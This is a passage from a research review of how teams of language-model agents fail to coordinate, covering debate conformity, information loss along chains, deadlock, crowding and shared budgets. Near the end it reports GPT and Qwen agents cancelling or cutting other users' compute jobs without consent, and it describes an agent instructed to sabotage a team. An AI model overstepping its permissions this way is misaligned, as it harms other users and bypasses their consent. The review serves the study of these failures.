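A more direct test is to give an agent all the facts and see whether it answers correctly. Chu and Shen did this with a manual of 1,024 codes, written compactly enough to reach the reader in full. The reader, a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right when they let it write eight times as much reasoning before answering, so the three errors were failures to use information it had received.

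In another task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered, another knew the product's specifications, and the group had to decide whether they matched. After discussion, groups of the same model were wrong in 7 of 60 cases. In all seven, a relevant fact had never reached the receiving agent. These errors could easily be mistaken for bad reasoning, though the model answered correctly when it had every fact. The protocol had advised the first speaker to send at most two facts, but that agent held three relevant ones. When both agents could send up to four facts, the groups got all 60 cases right, which suggests that the designer's limit was largely to blame.

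Forced disclosure nearly eliminated the failures in HiddenBench. This is compatible with the claim that integration is the bottleneck, because HiddenBench and Silo-Bench make different things difficult. In HiddenBench's village evacuation, an agent with all the facts has only about a dozen sentences to read and three destinations to compare. The hard part is realising that a supply truck is worth mentioning. In Silo-Bench, agents know that all their data matters, so they have little trouble choosing what to send. But they have to collect data from up to 99 others and calculate an exact result, which one mistake can make wrong.

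Forcing agents to disclose their data would therefore probably help small Silo-Bench groups but help large ones much less, because even a single agent with all the data usually fails at that scale. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues can both be right about their own tasks, but neither result shows which of the two failures is the main one in language-model teams generally.

### Signals that work but mean different things

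Agents can also receive every message but understand it differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied this with a game in which agents invent their own signals. One agent, the sender, sees whether a light is red or green and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal and either opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one right action, and both agents gain a point if the receiver chooses it and lose a point if not. Agents play both roles over time, but the sender never sees the receiver's action, the receiver never sees the light, and nobody tells them which action goes with which colour.

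The agents are simple learning programs, not language models. Each keeps a record of the reward that a signal has brought when it sent the signal for a given colour, or took a given action on receiving it. Suppose that opening the switch is right for red and closing it is right for green, and that agents A and B settle on these uses:

| Signal | A sends it for | A's action on receiving it | B sends it for | B's action on receiving it |
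|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" | red | close | green | open |
| "di" | green | open | red | close |

Two agents, A and B, can succeed in every exchange while using the same signals in opposite ways. If the light is red, A sends "ba" and B opens the switch. If it is green, B sends "ba" and A closes the switch. The other signal, "di", works just as well. But if A heard its own signal for red, it would close the switch instead of opening it. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding. Both agents always get the full reward, so neither has a reason to change.

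The problem starts when a third agent, C, joins. C should open the switch when A sends "ba" and close it when B sends "ba". But C keeps one record for each signal, regardless of who sent it, so no single response to "ba" works with both A and B.

Kondylidis and colleagues let agents learn for 10,000 rounds, then changed who could play with whom and ran another 10,000. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Alignment measures how similarly the agents use signals, and a score of 1 means they use them identically.

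| Starting group | Alignment | Reward | Change | Alignment after | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.48 | 1.00 | A third joins | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three agents, two of which never play together | 0.68 | 0.99 | All pairs play | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Three agents, all pairs play | 0.98 | 0.99 | A fourth joins | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A wrong action loses a point, so an average reward of 0.71 means about 86% of actions were right. The restricted group got almost everything right before its partners mixed.

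The table of signals shows how this can happen. Suppose the two agents that never play together both learn from B. Both will then use the signals as A does. When they meet, one sends "ba" for red and the other closes the switch. They fail because they use the signals in the same way. This also fits the alignment of 0.68, since the average is 2/3 if half of the groups agree completely and only one of the three pairs agrees in the other half. When all three agents play together from the start, they can't settle into this pattern, because there are only two ways to use the signals and three agents can't all be opposite to one another.

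No agent in the restricted group was doing badly by its own record, so this is a clear case of a group failing while its members behave correctly. Language models are unlikely to fail in quite this way, because they start with the same human languages and can ask what a word means. But the result shows that a team can have a record of success without shared understanding, and that a misunderstanding may stay hidden until someone changes the team.

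Some evidence suggests that language models misread one another in practice. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 456 records in which agents failed to communicate or deliberate effectively. In 98 of them, agents interpreted the task, a term or the answer they were looking for differently. In only 29, an agent or part of the system failed to pass on relevant information clearly. The figure of 29 may be too low, because a missing fact is harder to spot in a transcript than a clash of interpretations.

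### Passing facts down a chain

Meaning can also change gradually as agents pass a message on. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate texts into another language and back 100 times. In one original news report, a lorry driver had to pay a fine after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus had to pay. After 50, the bus received compensation, and after 100, a small car did. With one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, news reports lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French.

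Few working systems translate a text back and forth like this, but many have agents summarise for one another. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word article about a library renovation through 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each instructed to share the important parts with the next. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived. The name of the city always survived, but the vote count survived in only 30% of chains, and most quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt disappeared within a few steps.

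Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed ten texts along chains of agents. The texts made the same claims about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, they started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. An agent at the end of such a chain can hardly tell a firm finding from a guess, which it must do to combine the claim with other evidence.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves that, in a chain where no new evidence enters, each step loses the same share of the remaining signal. If every step preserves 95% of the signal, six steps preserve 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%. The library article lost most of its details early in the chain. A constant rate that left 34% of the details after 100 steps would have left 81% after 20, but by then about two-thirds were already gone. Later copies mostly repeated a summary that was already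 short, so the first few agents to shorten a message may matter more than the length of the chain.

A chain of agents can pass on facts with little loss if the agents are capable and know that they should preserve everything. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave agents work briefs containing 12 facts, such as deadlines and the names of the people responsible, and told each to pass on the complete brief. After six steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, preserved between 61% and 82%, depending on the format.

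Instructions probably explain part of the difference between Zeng's results and the library article. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with chains of 15 agents and found that meaning faded faster when the agents weren't told to be as accurate as possible. When Gemini's copies dropped the vote count, they did roughly what Ghafouri and Ferrara had asked. An agent that must choose the important parts has to guess what a later agent will need, so whoever wrote the instruction is partly responsible for this kind of loss.

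Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. In chains run by the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. Three steps later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The true name survived about as often in chains that Zeng left alone. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, so an agent could have noticed and corrected it only by checking the original source.

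## How does discussion turn a correct answer into a wrong one?

In the usual form of debate between language models, every agent gets the same question, answers it alone and explains its answer. Each agent then reads the others' answers and explanations and gives a revised answer, often for several rounds. At the end, the group takes the majority answer or a moderator chooses one. Unlike in a hidden profile, no agent has a private fact, so a group that loses a correct answer has weighed the answers wrongly.

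One school maths problem used in such debates asks how many guests would make two party venues cost the same. One venue charges $200, plus about $5 a head for food from elsewhere. The other charges $25 a head with food included. The answer is 10. Suppose agent A says 10, while B and C forget the food and say 8. A can check their answer and find that with 8 guests the venues would cost $240 and $200. If A points this out, B and C can correct themselves. But if A only considers how many agents gave each answer, it may switch to 8, and all three will then agree on the wrong answer.

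An agent that can't check an answer may do best to adopt the majority's answer, like a follower in an informational cascade. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Answers lost in debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared each group's majority answer before discussion and after two rounds of debate. They tested ten groups of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The questions covered common sense (CommonsenseQA), exam subjects (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K). The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after debate for five of the groups.

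| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

After debate, all ten groups did worse on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but the largest are not. On MMLU, the group of one Llama and two Mistral agents scored 28% after debate, below the 34% that a Mistral agent scored alone.

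Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues suspected that the agents put agreement ahead of correctness, so they told the agents to maximise a payoff that depended only on correct answers. This did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers the agents abandoned, and in many cases the number rose. The result doesn't show whether the agents were favouring agreement for its own sake, because an agent that judges the majority to be probably right has even more reason to follow it when only correct answers are rewarded.

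Agents may also change their answers for reasons unrelated to their peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions. When the copies disagreed on a question, each answered it again under three separate conditions: seeing no other answers, seeing the others' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning. The agents changed 37% of their answers when they saw no others. Of the answers they kept in that condition, they switched 29% to a peer's answer when they saw the others' answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

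The majority was right 77.35% of the time whether agents read their peers' full reasoning or reconsidered alone. Reading the reasoning corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, compared with reconsidering alone.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its model, agents revise their beliefs in response to one another's answers, but their average belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. In a simpler model, every agent copies the answer of a randomly chosen member, possibly itself, in each round. If two of three agents start out right, the group will eventually agree on the right answer with probability 2/3, whereas an immediate vote would certainly be right. If only one starts out right, the probability is 1/3, and a vote would certainly be wrong. Discussion can improve on these odds only if agents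 are more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one, for example because they check answers first.

Even when accuracy rises over rounds of discussion, the other agents' responses may contribute little to the gain. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, told small open-weight models to answer before explaining, then let them revise twice after reading the group's responses. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 26.5 points in groups of two and 26.6 points in groups of thirty. Because these gains are nearly equal, the agents may have benefited mostly from the chance to reason before answering again.

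### One agent against a unanimous group

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested how well a correct agent resists a majority. The agent first answered alone and continued only if it was correct. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, as actors did in the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity. In one example, the agent has to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, and the peers all say Rome. Llama-3.1-8B gave in on 90% of questions, Qwen3.6-27B on 39%, Gemma-4-E4B on 25% and Qwen3.5-4B on 8%.

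All these agents were competent, since they had also answered each step of the question correctly on its own. Whether they gave in depended partly on whether the transcript showed their own earlier answer. When Ni and Zou hid it, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The three models tested gave more weight to a text when the prompt presented it as their own previous answer than as a peer's. Leaving an agent's earlier answers out of its prompt, perhaps to save space, may therefore make the agent much easier to sway.

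Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity. Some agents that had switched to "Rome" still showed traces of "Spain", the unstated step towards the right answer, "Madrid", even when their earlier answer was hidden. This doesn't prove that the agents still treated "Madrid" as the answer internally, because a model can work out "Spain" from the question while giving a different answer.

An agent's written explanation doesn't reliably show why it changed its answer. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answers, this early answer matched the final one 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. When agents reconsidered without peers, the two matched only 13% to 35% of the time. In many debates, agents seem to choose their new answer before writing the argument for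 it.

### Who had the right answer to begin with?

Experiments with scripted peers show that a majority can sway a correct agent, but they don't measure how often this happens in real debates. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, researchers at Virginia Tech ran 7,300 tasks with groups of mostly small open-weight models, typically three, five or seven to a group. Most debates lasted up to five rounds. The researchers compared each group's first majority answer with its final answer on six sets of questions, covering subjects such as finance, medicine and ethics.

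| First majority | Final answer | Share of debates |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 20.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.6% |

Discussion corrected a wrong majority far more often than it overturned a right one, but some of these corrections may not be real. In nearly half of the debates, at least one agent gave no definite answer at some point, and an agent that answers late can appear to have changed its mind. On the medical questions, the first majority was wrong in 93% of debates, yet most ended with the right answer. Hardly any of them had begun with a correct minority, so many of the first answers may have been missing.

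A correct minority prevailed in 5.8% of debates and lost in 13.5%, so it won about 30% of the time. Its chances fell as groups grew, from 41% in groups of three to 22% in groups of five and 12% in groups of seven. This makes sense because a lone correct agent needs to convince only one other agent to form a majority in a group of three, but three others in a group of seven. A vote without discussion would have overruled all of these minorities, so discussion did not cause their disadvantage, though it usually failed to overcome it.

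Clear cases of discussion misleading correct members are uncommon. About 44% of the debates ended with a wrong answer. Of these failures, only 8% began with a right majority and about 31% with a right minority. In the remaining three-fifths, no agent seems to have started with the right answer, so most failures are better explained by members who could not answer the question. Consistent with this, giving agents access to documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three to seven agents made no significant difference.

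On ethics questions, however, discussion overturned a correct majority in 12% of debates and corrected a wrong one in only 3%. A plausible reason is that it's harder for an agent to show that an ethical answer is right than to show what a party venue costs, so the others have little evidence except how many agents agree.

### Premature consensus

The Virginia Tech researchers also classified what went wrong in 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round. A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each debate and proposed short labels for its errors, with evidence from the transcript. The researchers merged duplicate labels, sorted the results into six broad categories, and grouped the labels that didn't fit to find types of error they had missed. Their taxonomy concentrates on how agents respond to one another, while MAST, an earlier taxonomy from Berkeley, covers failures of multi-agent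 systems more generally.

Its two most relevant types here are premature consensus and persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep using a mistaken interpretation after someone offers a correction or an alternative.

To check the taxonomy, three annotators per debate described the errors in 200 failed debates in their own words before seeing any labels. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the specific types. The automatic labels also agreed well with the annotators' final ones, scoring 0.84 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. These checks suggest that the labels describe failed debates well, but not that the labelled errors caused the failures.

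The researchers compared the failed debates with 500 successful ones. Persistent wrong framing appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group. The researchers conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them.

This contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers used different prompts to label the two groups. The prompt for failed debates presupposed that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones did not reveal the outcome. An agreement is easier to call premature when you know it was wrong. Persistent wrong framing is even harder to separate from the outcome, since a group that keeps a mistaken interpretation to the end will usually give a wrong answer.

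Another test in the same paper avoids this problem. It pairs 304 debates by question, with one debate in each pair ending in the right answer and the other in a wrong one. A model labelled the debates without being told which were which. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split nearly evenly between right and wrong answers. Agents may often agree without checking, whether or not their answer is correct.

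The researchers used these debates to test an early-warning system. After each round, it predicts whether a given error will begin in the next one, using only the pattern of answers and the agents' stated confidence. For premature consensus, it was correct for 66% of debates, compared with 56% for a system that never warns. Even a perfect warning of premature consensus would reveal little about whether the group would reach a wrong answer, because premature consensus was about as common in debates that ended well. The system did better at predicting that a group would fail to recover after an agent had given no answer (89%, compared with 69% for never warning), but a simple rule that warns whenever an agent abstains did about as well.

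Labelled errors peak in the second round, when agents first read one another's answers. Reasoning errors then become less common and consensus problems more common. Some of this shift is inevitable, because agents cannot conform to answers they have not yet seen. The agents' confidence is a poor warning sign. It rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by about 6 points in those that ended with a right one, and it finished near 90 in both.

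Debate can make agreement less informative even when it barely changes accuracy. Batra and colleagues compared three copies of a model that debated with three copies that reconsidered alone. Debate improved accuracy over a simple vote by about one point at most. But in every 100 questions, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3 to 7 more times after debating than after reconsidering alone.

To measure how much independence the agents had lost, Batra and colleagues calculated the number of independent voters that three agents are worth:

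3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and they count as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three debaters were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds. Agents that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. Someone who sees three agents agree after a long debate therefore has little more evidence than one agent's answer would provide.

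### Averaging away the expert

A group can also lose a correct answer by compromising on it. Pappu and colleagues tested this with an exercise from organisational psychology in which a team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. The score is the sum of how many places each item is from its position in NASA's ranking, so lower is better. One of the four agents received NASA's reasoning, and in some runs the experimenters told the whole team which agent was the expert.

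The expert alone had an average error of about 15, while its team had an error of about 25, whether or not the others knew who the expert was. When all four agents received NASA's reasoning, the team's error was about 16, so discussion did little harm by itself. The team lost accuracy by mixing the expert's view with less informed ones. In one conversation, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the expert's points, then proposed ranking the unit eighth as a compromise.

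Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item 12th, and the other three agents rank it 4th. Averaging the four rankings would put it 6th, six places too high. Larger teams give the expert's view even less weight, and Pappu and colleagues found that teams fell further behind the expert as they grew from two members to eight.

When the team knew who the expert was, its members were at fault by the rule-following standard, because they had been instructed to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging. Pappu and colleagues then used an automated search to find a better prompt. The new prompt presented exact copying of the expert as the safest strategy, and it reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone still did better, at 13.6.

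Teams whose members proposed more compromises had larger losses on the Moon exercise (*r* = 0.55) and on a student president election task (*r* = 0.69), but the link was not significant on a third exercise, about survival at sea. It is hard to tell from these correlations whether compromise caused the losses, because a team that defers completely to its expert gets the expert's score by definition. The agents were also copies of two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

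On ordinary benchmarks, where teams included stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the evidence for lost expertise is weaker. Pappu and colleagues report losses of 6.3% to 41.1% relative to the share of questions that at least one member got right, though they describe these losses as falling short of the best member. Compared with the best single model, teams scored only 0.5 to 2 percentage points lower on four benchmarks and 10.5 points lower on the fifth. When the experimenters named the agent with the most expertise on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four benchmarks and came within half a point of it on the other. They still sometimes answered wrong when the named expert had been right. On the hardest benchmark, at least one member was right on 47.5% of questions, but the team was right on only 36%.

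Compromise also limits the damage a bad member can do. Suppose the item belongs in 4th place, three agents put it there, and a saboteur puts it in 12th. Averaging again gives 6th place, which is only two places off. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the team's results hardly suffered. They ran each condition only three times, so the size of the protection is uncertain. A team that copied its named expert exactly would have no such protection if that expert were the saboteur.

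## What goes wrong when agents act at the same time on a shared resource?

Agents in a debate only have to agree on an answer, but agents that share files, budgets or calendars also interfere with one another's work. They often have to act before they know what the others are doing.

Suppose agents A and B must each hold the same two files at once to edit them, and only one agent can hold a file at a time. A takes the first file and B takes the second. A then waits for B to release the second file, while B waits for A to release the first. Each agent has taken a free file and left alone one that was in use, but neither will ever finish. Programmers call this a deadlock.

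The standard example goes back to an exam question that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, no forks remain and everyone waits forever.

Lehmann and Rabin, in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no fixed rule can guarantee that identical philosophers avoid deadlock. If the philosophers all start in the same state and act in step, each sees the same situation and does the same thing, so their states stay identical. Nobody ever eats, because if one philosopher held two forks, all five would, and there are only five forks. Unlike the two generals' problem, this one has easy solutions, because anything that makes the philosophers differ can break the pattern. For example, they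 could flip coins to decide which fork to reach for first.

### Five copies of a model at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this problem to groups of five copies of a language model. On each turn, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. An agent that held both forks automatically ate and put them down. The instructions explained deadlock and told the agents to avoid it, but did not say how. A game lasted up to 30 turns.

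| Model | Deadlocks, all acting at once | Deadlocks, acting one at a time | Meals per turn, all acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |

Agents that chose at random had the fewest deadlocks, although with only 20 or 30 games per model, the difference from GPT-5.2 could be chance. The deadlock rates also exaggerate the harm, because a game counts as a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could release its fork on the next turn. Three of the models served more meals than the random agents despite deadlocking more often.

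Acting one at a time solved the problem for most models, because each agent could see which forks were already taken. Claude and Grok still failed, but for a different reason. Claude's agents spent about 36% of their actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's, and ran out of time. The benchmark also counts this as a deadlock, even though the agents were not waiting in a circle for one another's forks.

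Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried most of their repairs only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst. One round of messages before each action barely changed its deadlock rate (87%), but three rounds eliminated deadlocks. In a single round, all five agents announce their plans before hearing anyone else's, so identical agents may announce the same plan. Further rounds let them respond to one another. Showing the agents what had happened on the last few turns made no detectable difference.

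Changing the instructions worked as well as three rounds of messages. In one version, even-numbered agents had to take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left. Agents 0 and 1 then both reach first for the fork between them, and the loser waits empty-handed, so the five agents can never each hold one fork. Deadlocks fell to zero and the group ate more than under any other instructions, but it shared the meals less evenly. Telling agents to occasionally wait a turn or two also eliminated deadlocks.

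Asking the agents to predict what their neighbours would do cut deadlocks to 5%. That prompt also advised them to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab a fork at once, so prediction may not have caused the drop. *Theory of Scene* (2026) argues that an agent gains little from predicting a copy of itself, because the prediction only reproduces its own uncertainty about what to do. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds a related pattern in two-player games, where copies of the same model tend to do well when they must make the same choice and badly when they must make different ones.

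Groups of ten Gemini agents deadlocked in only 10% of games, probably because a deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten agents than with five. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether a model coordinates. Their repairs show that the protocol matters a great deal, but deadlock rates under the same protocol ranged from 25% to 90%, so the choice of model matters too.

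### Making the same sensible choice

Identical agents can also crowd onto one resource when another is free. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini each chose between two roads every day. Travel time on a road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey.

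In one version, the agents knew only their own recent routes and travel times. A driver who had just spent 95 minutes on one road could work out that the other was nearly empty, so switching made sense. But nearly all the drivers had taken the same road, so they switched together and moved the traffic jam to the other one. This happened day after day, and the average journey took 96 minutes.

When the agents were told which road had been less crowded the day before, the average journey fell to 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver who switched alone would have cut a 95-minute journey to 26 minutes.

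These agents' behaviour is hard to call reasonable after the first few days, because their own travel times showed that the others had not switched. Claude Haiku and Gemini also followed the tip less often after the warning, but did not settle on one road, and groups of 20 people stayed near an even split. Warning only some of the agents helped, because the different messages made them behave differently, so they spread out across the roads. When 5 of 20 agents got the warning and the rest got the previous day's travel times, the average travel time was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when all 20 got the travel times.

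Anthropic has seen the same uniformity in more open-ended work. When 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half chose a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

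Anthropic describes such agents as "low variance". Agents differ only in their context, their model and the software around them, so if these are similar, the agents will act alike. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different contexts and come from different companies.

Similar choices do more damage when capacity is limited. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often can help one agent, but the advantage disappears when they all do it. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's willingness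 to collaborate.

### Avoiding conflict by working apart

Agents can also avoid collisions by having little to do with one another. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game over 12 hours, with a forum and a shared code repository. To add work to the main version, an agent opens a pull request, which the group then merges or leaves out. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

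Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but they avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files rather than by coordinating better. Anthropic measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents, and for these two models it was very little. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

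Human programmers also divide up code to avoid conflicts, so agents that keep to their own files aren't necessarily failing. The division becomes a failure if the parts have to fit together and nobody checks that they do. The experiment can't show whether sharing more would have helped, because all the games were bad.

### A budget that nobody manages

Agents that work for different people have different information and different aims, so they are less likely to make identical choices. But each looks after its own user, and there may be nobody looking after the group as a whole. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this problem in 77 scenarios across four environments: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group bookings. All but the three merge-queue scenarios form a benchmark called MAMUBench.

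They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two GPT models (GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra) and Qwen3.8-max, though not all five in every environment. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator that served every user with a silent team and a communicating team. Both teams had one agent per user, but only agents in the communicating team could message one another. The users' wishes competed but left room for compromise, and the researchers chose requests that each model could handle individually.

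In the budget environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens that is too small for all their jobs. One scenario has four researchers and 100 million tokens:

- Nadia needs 72 million for tests that will inform Monday's decision on a product launch.
- Viktor needs 54 million for ten experiments, and the later ones add less than the first few.
- Omar needs 72 million for routine checks and is happy to drop as many as necessary.
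- Rosa needs 90 million but can wait until Friday.

One sensible plan would run all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's, for 99 million tokens, and stop the rest. But all the jobs start automatically, and together they use about 320,000 tokens a minute. If nobody stops any of them, the budget runs out after a little over five hours. Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs need 15 hours each, and even the first half of Rosa's needs seven and a half. The four agents can therefore use up the whole budget without finishing anything, even if they never disagree.

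Paliskara and colleagues scored each group by the value of the jobs it finished, as a share of the value the best possible plan would have produced. The agents knew why each job mattered but did not see the values used for scoring.

| Model | Silent team | Communicating team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |

Messages helped here, but the communicating teams still achieved less than half of what the coordinator did. Participation fell as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also scored worse, and their lower scores were linked most strongly to the tokens they spent on jobs that never finished.

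An agent that does nothing while its user's jobs run breaks no rule. It is less clear that the agent is acting reasonably, because a shared dashboard shows it the budget and everyone's jobs. Omar's agent, for example, could see that demand was far too high, and Omar had already told it to drop jobs in that case.

Some agents broke the puzzle's assumption that every member behaves correctly. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. The cluster's rules let any agent cancel any job, but doing so without asking was still misbehaviour. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so misbehaviour can even raise a group's score. Opus 5 never interfered in this way, which makes its shortfall better evidence of a failure between agents.

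The main repair was to add a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. Every version of the lead, including those that could only give advice, improved the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 points. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. That comparison is unfair to the coordinator because its instructions ended "Do your best for everyone", while every lead had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares.

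### Which fix should go first?

The merge queue is a similar problem with four agents. Each has to repair a piece of software and get the change merged before a release, but every change needs time on one or two shared test machines. In one scenario, the changes need 130 minutes in total on a single machine and the release is in 105 minutes, so the best plan drops only the change that improves some documentation examples and keeps the one that closes a security hole.

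The agents had instructions in their notes to merge the most valuable set of changes and let the least critical one wait. But each user explained only the stakes of their own change, so an agent had to learn about the other changes before it could compare them. Averaged over three scenarios, communicating teams achieved 81% of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators achieved 92% and 93%. The teams merged only 19% to 49% of pairs of changes in order of value. A random order would get half of the pairs right, so the teams seem not to have ranked the changes by value.

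In the hardest scenario, adding only a lead lowered the score from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. Telling the agents the right priority order raised Opus 5 to 97% but Sonnet 5 only to 67%. Sonnet 5 reached 95% when its agents also had to drop the last change on the list. With a lead, the priority order and the instruction to drop the last change, both models reached at least 95%. Each figure comes from four or five runs. The results show that a team can carry out a good plan, but the researchers supplied the ranking, which the coordinator would otherwise have had to work out itself.

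### The clinic

In the clinic environment, urgent patients phone a clinic with no free appointments. To book one of them, an agent must take a routine patient's appointment and rebook that patient. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has 17 to 52 agents. A case counts as a success only if the urgent patient is booked by the deadline and the displaced patient is rebooked.

The facts that make a case urgent come either in one call or spread over several. In one case where they are spread out, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin phones to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter phones another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put her father on an antibiotic. According to his chart, he needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin. Neither call sounds urgent alone, but together with the chart they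 mean he has to come in today.

| Model | Facts in one call: team / coordinator | Scattered facts: team / coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 71% / 83% | 70% / 85% |
| Sonnet 5 | 85% / 89% | 45% / 60% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93% / 97% | 57% / 93% |
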